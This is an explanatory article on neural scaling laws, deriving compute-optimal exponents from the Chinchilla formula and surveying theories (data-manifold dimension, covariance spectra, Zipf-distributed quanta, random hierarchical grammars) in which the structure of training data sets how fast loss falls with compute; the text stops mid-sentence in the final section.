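# How the structure of training data affects what neural networks gain from more compute

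## What a scaling law says about the return to compute

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers obtain one by training many networks, mostly small ones, and fitting a curve to their errors. The curves are smooth enough that AI developers use them to plan training runs much larger than any in the fit, and forecasters use them to estimate how much ten or a thousand times more computation would reduce the error. But the fitted numbers differ between studies, as do the training data, networks and training methods. A forecaster who wants to apply a curve fitted on one kind of data to another has to know which of these differences matter.

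### Loss, parameters and compute

Most of the evidence concerns language models. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over text that was not in the training data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss cannot reach zero because the earlier words of a text do not fully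 determine the next one.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, a program runs text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. D is the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used in training. For transformers, the standard architecture for language models, C is about 6ND when training makes a single pass over the data. The factor of 6 comes from a simple count by Kaplan and colleagues. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations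 in more detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and every total was within 10% of 6ND.

### The standard formula

Modern work on scaling laws starts with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of data. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains error fell as a power law, so every doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. The exponent, which sets that percentage, ranged from about 0.07 for language modelling to 0.35 for image classification.

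Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended this to model size and compute, and advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on nearly every test with the same training compute, although Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Later work attributed the disagreement between the two groups largely to how each counted parameters.

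The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs has become the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which even an ideal predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The last term is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set the size of each penalty, and the parameter exponent α_N and the data exponent α_D set how fast each one shrinks.

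The formula is a convenience more than a law of nature, and why the penalties should follow power laws is a question for theory. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that a small neural network fitted to the same runs predicted held-out losses with about half the formula's squared error. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula with smaller errors in most of its comparisons. The standard formula is still used because its five constants are easy to interpret and use in algebra.

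### From two exponents to one

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. Choosing N then settles D as well, since D = C/(6N), and a larger model gets fewer tokens. Enlarging the model shrinks the parameter term and swells the data term, so the best size is the one at which a small change in N makes the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α_N · A/N^α_N = α_D · B/D^α_D

At the optimum, then, the two penalties keep a fixed proportion to each other whatever the budget, and they have to fall at the same rate. Substituting D = C/(6N) into this condition gives the best allocation:

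N ∝ C^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and D ∝ C^(α_N/(α_N + α_D))

Putting either of these back into its own penalty term gives the curve that matters for forecasting:

L − E = K · C^(−α_C), where α_C = α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D)

Here K is a single coefficient that combines A and B, and α_C is the compute exponent.

Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the standard formula to the Chinchilla data and got E = 1.817, A = 478, B = 2,144, α_N = 0.347 and α_D = 0.367, so α_C is about 0.18. For Chinchilla's size and token count, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.082 nats and a data penalty of 0.074. The predicted loss is 1.97, of which only 0.156 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 49 times as much compute, a factor of 2^(1/α_C), and would lower the total loss to about 1.90.

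Halving the parameter penalty takes 7.4 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 6.6 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both penalties takes 7.4 × 6.6, or about 49, times the compute.

The compute needed to halve the reducible loss is very sensitive to the exponent α_C. At α_C = 1/6, it takes 64 times the compute. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, implies about 91 times. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports exponents of 0.205 and 0.236 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Those give α_C = 0.110, which implies more than 500 times. The gap between 49 and 500 can't be attributed to the data alone, because the two fits also come from different models and fitting procedures.

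The best allocation depends only on the ratio of α_N to α_D, whereas the return to compute depends on how large they are. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a web corpus, and on computer code from GitHub. The best model size grew as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on the code, close to the C^0.49 from their main dataset, and they took this as a sign that their results did not depend on the dataset. That is a reasonable conclusion about the allocation, but the return to compute could still have differed. If both exponents were twice as large for code, α_C would also be twice as large, but the allocation would be the same.

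### Three curves that look alike

Several experiments designed to answer different questions produce similar curves, in which error falls as some measure of scale increases. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla exponents.

| Curve | What grows | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the penalty in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-limited | Parameters, with data plentiful | α_N = 0.347 | 7.4 times the parameters |
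| Data-limited | Tokens, with a model large enough not to matter | α_D = 0.367 | 6.6 times the tokens |
| Compute-optimal | Both, in the best proportion | α_C = 0.178 | 49 times the compute |

The compute exponent is always smaller than either of the others, and when they are equal it is exactly half of each. Someone who mistook the data exponent for the compute exponent would expect 6.6 times the compute to halve the reducible loss, but the compute needed is seven times that. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which applies the same formula to insurance pricing, warns that comparing the two exponents cannot determine how both inputs should grow, because at a fixed budget more of one means less of the other.

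A good deal of theory, and many small experiments, produce only data exponents, which differ from compute exponents. In an early example, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.066 in the amount of data, D, for word-level language models, but the best model size also grew roughly as D^0.69. If the number of passes over the data stays the same, compute then grows roughly as D^1.69, and the exponent per unit of compute is nearer 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues reported separate exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These are much smaller than the Chinchilla values mainly because their equations have no floor, so they describe the decline of the whole loss, most of which cannot decline according to the later fits.

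Developers often train models off the compute-optimal curve. A developer who has run out of new text can only enlarge the model, which leaves the data penalty unchanged. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula implies that even an infinitely large model would still have 0.074 of the 0.156 nats of reducible loss. Increasing compute about sixtyfold, with model and data growing in balance, would reach the same loss. Many other developers leave the curve on purpose, training smaller models on far more tokens because small models are cheaper to run. The widely remembered Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses.

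### What a change of data could alter

A different training corpus could change the floor, the coefficients or the exponents, and each change would affect a forecast differently.

A change in the floor moves the whole curve up or down without changing the return to compute. If the floors differ because the models are predicting different text, comparing their losses also means little. A model with a loss of 1.5 on highly regular text need not be better than one with a loss of 2 on erratic, chatty text. The floor can still affect the exponent estimated from a fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a published series of models with and without the floor term E, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

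Lowering the coefficient has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant factor, whatever the budget. If K falls by 10% and α_C is 1/6, the reducible loss is 10% lower at every budget. Matching that with compute alone would take 0.9^(−6), or about 1.9 times as much. This factor is called the compute multiplier. A multiplier this large requires both penalties to shrink. If better data lowered only B by 10%, the effect would be the same as having 1.33 times as many tokens, and the compute multiplier would also be 1.33 under the refitted exponents. Changes in training method can also lower the coefficient while barely changing the exponent. When Hestness and colleagues switched the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) for their character-level language models, the curve dropped by about 5% and its exponent hardly moved, from 0.094 to 0.095.

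A higher exponent gives no advantage at the scale where the two curves meet, but its advantage grows with compute beyond that point. Suppose α_C rises from 0.16 to 0.18. When compute on the new curve has grown by a factor s from the meeting point, compute on the old curve must grow by s^(0.18/0.16) to reach the same reducible loss, so the multiplier is s^0.125. This is only 1.3 after a tenfold increase, but about 2.4 after a thousandfold increase and 5.6 after a millionfold. It exceeds the multiplier from a 10% cut in the coefficient only once compute has grown roughly two-hundredfold, which is more than many published experiments span. A ranking of two datasets that is correct at the scale of a small study can therefore be wrong at a much larger scale.

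The values 0.16 and 0.18 are, to two digits, the compute exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues extracted from the same Chinchilla runs by two methods. The standard formula gave 0.18, and their neural-network fit gave 0.16. A comparison between separately fitted studies could therefore reveal an effect of data on the exponent only if the effect were larger than this difference.

It also matters which exponent the data would change. Because α_C combines α_N and α_D, raising only one of them increases α_C by a smaller proportion. With the refitted numbers, a 10% increase in α_D alone increases α_C by less than 5%, and no increase in α_D, however large, could raise α_C above α_N.

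Early researchers leaned toward different ways of improving the exponent. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". Changing the architecture had not changed it, and they thought it probably depended on the problem domain or the data distribution. They suggested trying to filter or augment the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both of their exponents were below the one half they expected from simple theoretical arguments, and looked to future models and training approaches to raise them.

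## Theories in which the data set the exponent

For simple problems, classical statistics gives the exponent of 1/2 that Hoffmann and colleagues had expected. Someone who estimates the bias of a coin from D flips is typically off by about 1/√D, so the error falls with an exponent of 1/2 and the squared error with an exponent of 1. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) notes that virtually any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters gives one of these two exponents once the examples outnumber the parameters. Neural networks usually improve more slowly, and Hutter conjectured that any explanation of this would need data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can fully capture.

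Several theories assume that data contain an endless supply of things to learn. Depending on the theory, these are ever finer details of a curved surface, ever weaker directions of variation, or ever rarer pieces of knowledge. In each theory, a number that describes the data determines the exponent in the power law for the loss.

### Detail on a low-dimensional surface

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all such lists. Researchers picture them as points on a curved surface, or manifold, and call the number of independent directions along it the intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that a trained network maps its data onto such a surface and uses additional parameters to divide the surface into smaller regions, with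 a separate simple approximation in each.

The exponent follows from geometry. Cutting a d-dimensional cube into small cubes of side s produces s^(−d) of them, so N parameters allow regions of side s = N^(−1/d). A network that used one constant per region would make errors proportional to s. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. These networks fit a flat, sloping piece in each region, and a flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴. This holds for cross-entropy as well as squared error, because the loss above the floor grows with the square of a small mistake in the predicted probabilities. Substituting for s gives

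L − E ∝ N^(−4/d), so α_N ≈ 4/d

If d is 8, α_N is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of parameters halves the reducible loss, provided data are plentiful. If d is 40, halving the reducible loss takes 1,024 times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data whose dimension they could choose. A randomly initialised "teacher" network labelled random inputs, using between 2 and 19 input features, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, because estimating it from the loss curve would have made the test circular. The estimates agreed closely with 4/α_N. In another experiment, they added together the outputs of teachers that each used different inputs. The exponent depended on the largest of the separate dimensions, not their sum, as they had predicted for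 students that can learn each part on its own.

Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also fitted the theory well, but language models did not. The parameter exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They considered this consistent with the theory because 4/d is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can learn an unusually simple function faster.

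The gap is probably wider than that. The 0.076 comes from an equation with no floor on the loss, whereas the geometric argument concerns the reducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.347 implies a dimension of only about 12, though the comparison is rough because the models and corpus differ. However, a measured dimension of 90 only requires the exponent to be at least 0.044. The method used to measure the dimension is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a dimension of about 7 when Sharma and Kaplan applied it to the tokens of a single passage. The theory has therefore not yet predicted an exponent for text.

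Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. If D training examples are scattered over the surface, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the same reasoning gives α_D ≈ 4/d. They called this resolution-limited scaling because the scarce resource limits how finely the network can resolve the surface.

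Bahri and colleagues also described a contrasting regime, variance-limited scaling, which concerns the resource that is not scarce. As a small network of fixed size is trained on more data, its loss approaches the best that a network of that size can do. The remaining gap comes from which examples the training set happens to contain, and it shrinks as 1/D whatever the data or architecture. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 across many combinations of dataset, network and loss function. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of scaling occur together: in any given setting, the scarce resource has an exponent that depends on the data, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. An exponent near 1 is therefore no reason for optimism about scaling, because it only describes how loss approaches a plateau. The standard formula also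 omits the change in exponent when data goes from scarce to plentiful, because its data penalty shrinks with the same exponent α_D at every model size.

Bahri and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the architecture fixed, a more direct test of whether data matter. α_D did not visibly change when they merged the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into fewer, broader ones, but it changed strongly when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. They inferred that image classifiers mostly learn the surface on which the inputs lie, almost regardless of the labels. However, the relationship between 4/α_D and the measured dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than with artificial teachers.

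### Weaker and weaker directions of variation

A second approach replaces the surface with the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix, which is easier to compute. If each example is a list of numbers, the covariance matrix records how every pair of entries varies together across the dataset. Its eigenvectors are the separate directions in which the data vary, and its eigenvalues measure the variation along each. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest.

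Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, plotted the spectra of CIFAR-10 and of Wikipedia articles that they had converted to vectors. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, both followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude:

λ_i ∝ i^(−(1+a))

Here a is a positive number that measures how quickly the spectrum decays. The spectrum had no gap separating informative directions from noise, so including more directions always captured a little more of the variation.

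The step from spectrum to loss is easiest to see in kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features to the data. Very wide neural networks behave like this when they train with small steps. With D examples, the fit can pin down roughly the D strongest directions, and the loss that remains is the variation in all the others:

Σ λ_i over i > D ≈ constant × D^(−a)

The data exponent is therefore a. If data are plentiful but the model has only N features, it can represent about N directions, so the parameter exponent is also a. Bahri and colleagues derived both results more carefully and confirmed them with random features on images of handwritten digits.

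The spectrum and the surface are closely related. On a d-dimensional surface, a kernel that can be differentiated t times has eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall exactly this fast, a equals t/d, so a lower dimension gives a steeper spectrum and a higher exponent.

This calculation assumes that the correct answer depends about equally on every direction. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* finds that, in general, the exponent depends on both the spectrum and how much the answer depends on each direction. If the answer depends mostly on the strong directions, the loss falls faster. Two datasets with identical inputs can therefore have different exponents if their tasks differ.

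Maloney and colleagues built a model in which both limits operate at once. They generated examples from M hidden features with a power-law spectrum and made each label a random weighted sum of all M. The learner received only N random mixtures of these features and fitted a linear regression to D examples, with a tuned penalty on large weights. Its loss closely followed

L = L₀ · (1/N + 1/D)^a

Maloney and colleagues summed up their model as "power-law in, power-law out". In it, the loss depends only on N when N is much smaller than D, and only on D when D is much smaller than N. It is best to increase both in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same for language models, although Maloney and colleagues warned that their analysis might not carry over to networks that learn their features.

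In this account, the network's remaining role is to extend the power law to more eigenvalues. The spectrum of a set of images with 3,072 entries each has at most 3,072 non-zero eigenvalues, however many images there are. Multiplying the entries by a larger random matrix only adds zeros to the spectrum. When Maloney and colleagues also passed the result through ReLUs, the power law continued past the original limit, up to the smaller of the number of features and the number of examples.

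The power law cannot continue past M, because once the model has more than M features or the dataset has more than M examples, there are no further directions to find. In this theory, performance then reaches a plateau. Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, derived a similar limit for a linear network that learns from noiseless data. Their power law holds over a window of training time that lengthens with the number of distinct eigenvalues. After that, the remaining error falls exponentially because the network has begun to learn even the weakest direction. For text, the curve would appear to flatten toward its floor in either case. The value of M for natural text is unknown, and experiments well below it would not reveal that the power law was about to end.

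### Rarer and rarer pieces of knowledge

Hutter's own model involves no geometry and no network. The learner meets labelled items one at a time, memorises each label, and makes a mistake whenever it meets an item for the first time. If item k has frequency p_k, the expected error after D examples is the chance that the next item is new:

error = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

The factor (1 − p_k)^D is the chance that item k has not appeared in D samples. It is close to zero when p_k is much larger than 1/D, so almost all of the error comes from items rarer than that. If there are m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/m). If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. If they follow a Zipf distribution, with p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)), the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent a/(1+a) is always below 1 and approaches 0 as a does. The learner is the same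 in all three cases, so the different rates come entirely from the data.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks and added model size. They supposed that predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, which they called quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often each quantum is needed follows a Zipf distribution. Each one takes up a fixed number of parameters and requires a fixed number of relevant examples to learn.

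Suppose a is 0.5, so the frequency of quantum k is proportional to k^(−1.5). For the frequencies to add up to 1, the most common quantum must account for 38% of predictions. The table shows a network that has learned the first 100 quanta, then the first 400, then the first 1,600.

| Quanta learned | Frequency of the last one learned | Predictions that need a missing quantum | Parameters | Data | Compute |
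|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 7.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 in 20,900 | 3.8% | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1,600 | 1 in 167,000 | 1.9% | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

The reducible loss is proportional to the third column, which halves at each step. Learning four times as many quanta takes four times as many parameters, so α_N = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. The last quantum learned is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer, so the training set has to be eight times larger to contain enough examples of it, and α_D = log 2 / log 8 = 1/3. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 4 × 8 = 32 times the compute, which makes α_C = log 2 / log 32 = 0.2. The formula for combining exponents gives the same value, (0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 + 1/3) = 0.2.

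For any value of a, the same steps give α_N = a, α_D = a/(1+a) and α_C = a/(2+a). Some papers define the Zipf exponent differently. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), for instance, defines it as the whole power, 1+a (1.5 in this example), so the parameter exponent is the Zipf exponent minus one.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks appeared with Zipf frequencies (a = 0.4). The average loss fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted power laws, although the curve for model size was noisier than the one for data. Performance on each subtask stayed flat and then improved abruptly. The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can be an average over many sudden gains, at least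 when the data are built from separate subtasks like these.

The evidence from real language models is more tentative. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to the losses of the six smallest of seven Pythia models, leaving out the largest, which broke the trend, and found an α_N of about 0.083. They then grouped next-token predictions by how each would change the model's parameters, treated each group as a quantum, and found group frequencies roughly consistent with that exponent. But for most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, so a typical prediction seems to draw on several quanta, whereas the simple derivation assumes one.

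### Where the network and its training come in

The network still matters in all of these theories. In the quantization model, it affects the coefficient but not the exponent. An architecture that stored each quantum in half as many parameters would need half the compute to reach any given loss.

In the surface theory, the network can change the exponent itself. The 4 in 4/d applies to a network that fits flat pieces, and it would be a 2 for a network limited to constants. The dimension d is that of the surface as the network represents it, so an architecture that found a lower-dimensional representation would have a higher exponent. Sharma and Kaplan thought most architectures find much the same surface in practice. They noted that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, had shown very similar exponents, but they did not compare dimensions across architectures. Bahri and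 colleagues found that widening a network raised its data exponent up to a critical width, and that learned features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

In the spectral theories, the exponent depends on the spectrum of the features that the network computes from the data. Maloney and colleagues noticed that their ReLU layer extended the power law but slightly reduced a. They conjectured that better architectures preserve the power law better.

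The exponent also depends on the training method, even for a linear model. Kernel regression finds the best fit to all the examples at once, which gives α_D = a. Large language models usually process each example once and update their parameters as they go. Worschech and Rosenow analysed this single-pass training, with small steps, for a linear network. They found that the error falls as training time to the power −a/(1+a), where training time is proportional to the number of examples. The network learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so directions with small eigenvalues take a long time. The remaining error is a sum of the same form as Hutter's, with eigenvalues in place of frequencies. If a is 0.5, switching from the best fit to a single pass lowers the data exponent from 1/2 to 1/3 on the same data.

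| Theory | Property of the data | α_N | α_D | α_C if compute is proportional to N × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Intrinsic dimension d | 4/d | 4/d | 2/d |
| Spectrum, best fit to all examples | Spectral decay a | a | a | a/2 |
| Spectrum, single pass | Spectral decay a | a | a/(1+a) | a/(2+a) |
| Quantization model | Zipf decay a | a | a/(1+a) | a/(2+a) |

The theories in the table disagree about how α_D relates to α_N, so measured exponents can help test them. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, α_N = 0.347 and α_D = 0.367, are nearly equal, which fits the top two rows. The bottom two would predict an α_D of 0.26. But the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues to the same runs gave α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28, and that α_D is closer to the 0.25 that the bottom rows predict. Which rows fit better therefore depends on the fitting procedure. Sharma and Kaplan observed that published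 data exponents are almost always slightly larger than parameter exponents, which none of the four rows allows for.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much it matters that networks learn their own features. Random features reproduce both the power law and the plateau, so Maloney and colleagues thought feature learning was probably not essential to scaling laws. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan analysed a solvable model in which feature learning can raise the exponent on hard tasks, roughly those that the untrained network's features represent poorly. The two positions are compatible, because the right data may be enough to produce a power law while the exponent still depends on how the network learns from them. Forecasters need the exponent, however, and a spectrum measured with fixed features could lead them to underestimate it.

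### How far the data explain scaling

Together these theories support the strong claim that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets. On this view, natural data contain structure at every level of detail, and a good network trained to predict all of it learns the most important parts first. Architecture, optimiser and training objective matter mainly when they limit learning. When they don't, the loss curve reflects the distribution of what is left to learn. Next-token prediction is a particularly good objective for learning this structure, since almost anything one can know about a text helps to predict it. A network trained only to label parts of speech could do well without learning most of it.

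The claim also comes with an explanation of why natural data would have power laws. Suppose that every distinction in the world divides into two finer ones, and that each level of detail contributes 71% as much to prediction in total as the level above it. Each level then has twice as many distinctions as the one above, each about a third as important. When all the distinctions are ranked by importance, their importance follows a power law with a = 0.5. Any other constant percentage below 100 also gives a power law, with a different a. The argument works only if the percentage stays roughly constant over many levels, which nobody has shown for text.

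If the claim is right, the choice of data can matter a great deal even when the exponent stays the same. Suppose a developer adds enough mathematics to a corpus to move some skill from rank 1,000,000 to rank 100,000. In the quantization model with a = 0.5, learning that skill then takes a tenth of the parameters and about 1/32 of the data, and so roughly 1/300 of the compute. The average loss on ordinary text need not improve.

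One objection is that the mathematics covers systems much simpler than a transformer. Worschech and Rosenow observe that theorists have explained scaling laws mainly for linear and random-feature models, usually with squared error. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) states that it is unclear how such models apply to large language models and that the role of learning dynamics has been little studied. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling and describes its causes as poorly understood.

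The use of squared error is a smaller problem than linearity, because cross-entropy behaves like squared error close to the right answer, and the teacher-student experiments gave the predicted exponents with both. Worschech and Rosenow also studied a two-layer nonlinear network that learns its features. Its error eventually fell exponentially when the inputs had a flat spectrum, but as a power law when they had a power-law spectrum. This supports the idea that the data's spectrum matters beyond linear models. However, the student network had exactly as many hidden units as the teacher that produced the labels, a match that designers of language models can't arrange.

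Another objection is that a covariance matrix only describes how pairs of quantities vary together. Someone could construct a corpus with the same spectrum as English but no grammar, facts or arguments. According to the spectral theories, the loss would fall along the same curve, although a model trained on this corpus would learn nothing that anyone would call a capability. Taken this way, the objection applies only to inferring capabilities from the exponent, not to the theory of the loss.

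It is a stronger objection to the claim that the covariance determines the loss. In the odd-or-even problem from Michaud and colleagues, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so a linear regression on the raw bits would do no better than guessing, yet a network with one hidden layer learned the subtasks. The covariance reflects the Zipf frequencies of the subtasks, but not how each answer depends on three bits jointly. Text adds another complication, because words have no covariance until they are converted to numbers. Maloney and colleagues used the embedding from GPT-2, a trained language model, so their Wikipedia spectrum partly reflects what that model had already learned.

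Power-law frequencies do not guarantee a scaling law either. A corpus of flips from coins with widely different biases could have a Zipf-like distribution, but a model would have nothing more to learn once it had estimated the biases. Nested structure can also change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped learning curve for data from a simple random grammar. Power-law losses also do not seem to require power-law data, since experiments on random graphs have produced such losses from data without power laws. A rival hypothesis therefore holds that many kinds of data share the same exponents and differ only in their coefficients.

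## Experiments with artificial hierarchical languages

In real text, word frequencies, correlations and nested phrases all occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them sets the exponent. An artificial language lets researchers change one and hold the others fixed. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of such languages called the Random Hierarchy Model. Its grammars are simple enough that theorists can calculate how much data a network should need to learn each part, then train networks to check the calculation. On these grammars, the rules of the language help set the exponent, as the theories about data predict, but two architectures trained on the same kind of sentences can have different exponents.

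### How the grammar works

Context-free grammars generate these languages, using rules that expand hidden symbols into strings of other symbols. A grammar of English might expand "sentence" into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then expand each phrase until only words remain. The Random Hierarchy Model has the same tree structure but uses random rules.

Every level of the tree has a vocabulary of v symbols. To produce a sentence, a program picks a symbol for the top of the tree, expands it into s symbols of the next level, expands each of those in the same way, and stops after L levels. A network receives only the s^L symbols at the bottom, which are the tokens. Each hidden symbol has m possible expansions, and the program picks one of them with equal probability. The expansions work like synonyms, since they all express the same hidden symbol.

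The rules are random except that no two hidden symbols on the same level may share an expansion. A group of s siblings therefore has only one possible parent. There are v^s ways to arrange s symbols, and the rules use v × m of them, so the fraction of groups that are grammatical is

f = v·m / v^s = m / v^(s−1)

If f is 1, every string is a possible sentence and the earlier tokens give no information about the last one. The smaller f is, the more the earlier tokens narrow down the last one.

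With v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, each symbol has four expansions, so 64 of the 256 possible pairs are grammatical and f is 1/4. A sentence has 16 tokens and takes 15 expansions to produce. The grammar generates 16 × 4^15 sentences, or about 17 billion, which is about one in a billion of all 16-token strings.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues first used the model for classification, in which a network reads a sentence and identifies the symbol at the top of the tree. Deep networks needed about v·m^L examples, which would be about 4,100 for this grammar. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible sentences. Deep networks also needed impractical amounts of data when they were trained in a way that barely changed their features.

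In some of these tests every possible string was grammatical, so the inputs did not lie on a low-dimensional surface and their covariance was the same in every direction. All of the structure was in the relationship between the tokens and the label, so it did not appear in the spectrum of the inputs, much as in the odd-or-even problem from Michaud and colleagues.

### How a network can find the hidden symbols

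Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied a task closer to language modelling in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, where a network predicts the last token of a sentence from all the others. The simplest strategy is to count how often each token follows each context, but the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length, and there are billions in the 16-token grammar.

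Four symbols in the tree contain all the information that the first 15 tokens give about the last one: its sibling, and the siblings of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. The last token's sibling is itself a token, but the other three are hidden symbols, which stand for groups of two, four and eight tokens. A network that could work out these three symbols would have a far smaller problem to solve, because it could predict the last token from four symbols instead of 15 tokens.

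A network can work out the hidden symbols from correlations. Suppose a hidden symbol can become either "b d" or "c a". The rest of the sentence depends on the hidden symbol but not on which pair replaces it, so the last token has the same probabilities whether "b d" or "c a" occurs at a given position. The network can group the pairs that have the same relationship to the last token, treat each group as a single symbol, and repeat the process on a sentence half as long.

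The difficulty is that the correlations are weak, and with limited data chance variation can hide them. The correlation between two tokens is the probability that they occur together, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. Every random choice of rule on the path between them in the tree dilutes it. Siblings come from a single rule. Tokens that share a grandparent but not a parent have three rules between them, and each further level adds two more. With k rules between two tokens, the typical squared correlation is

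(1 − f) / (v³·m^k)

In the example, each level reduces the squared correlation 16-fold, and so the correlation fourfold. The distance t between the tokens roughly doubles with each level, so the correlation falls approximately as t^(−β). The correlation-decay exponent β equals log m / log s, which is 2 here. Researchers can also measure β in ordinary text, so the argument could apply beyond artificial grammars.

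The size of the chance variation follows from ordinary statistics. Any given pair of tokens occurs together with a probability of about 1/v², so an estimate of this probability from D sentences has a variance of about 1/(v²·D). The correlation rises above this noise when

(1 − f) / (v³·m^k) > 1 / (v²·D), or D > v·m^k / (1 − f)

Apart from the factor 1 − f, the threshold is the number of ways to choose a common ancestor (v) and the k rules that lead from it to the two tokens (m^k). The same threshold applies to the correlation between the last token and a pair of tokens, because using pairs lowers the squared correlation and the noise variance by the same factor.

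### What each level costs

A network can learn which tokens form grammatical pairs from fewer than 100 examples in the 16-symbol grammar. This lets it use one earlier token. To make good use of the two tokens before that, it has to recover the hidden symbol above them, and there are three rules between those tokens and the last one. For the next level there are five, and then seven. Recovering ℓ levels of hidden symbols in this way takes about

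D_ℓ ≈ v·m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

examples.

This strategy is wasteful, because the network works out the hidden symbols separately at each position although the rules are the same throughout the sentence. A better strategy is to learn the expansions from the nearest pair, where the correlation is strongest, and apply them to all the other pairs. The network then has hidden symbols in place of tokens everywhere, and these are closer to the last token in the tree. Each further level adds only one rule to the path instead of two, so the number of examples is

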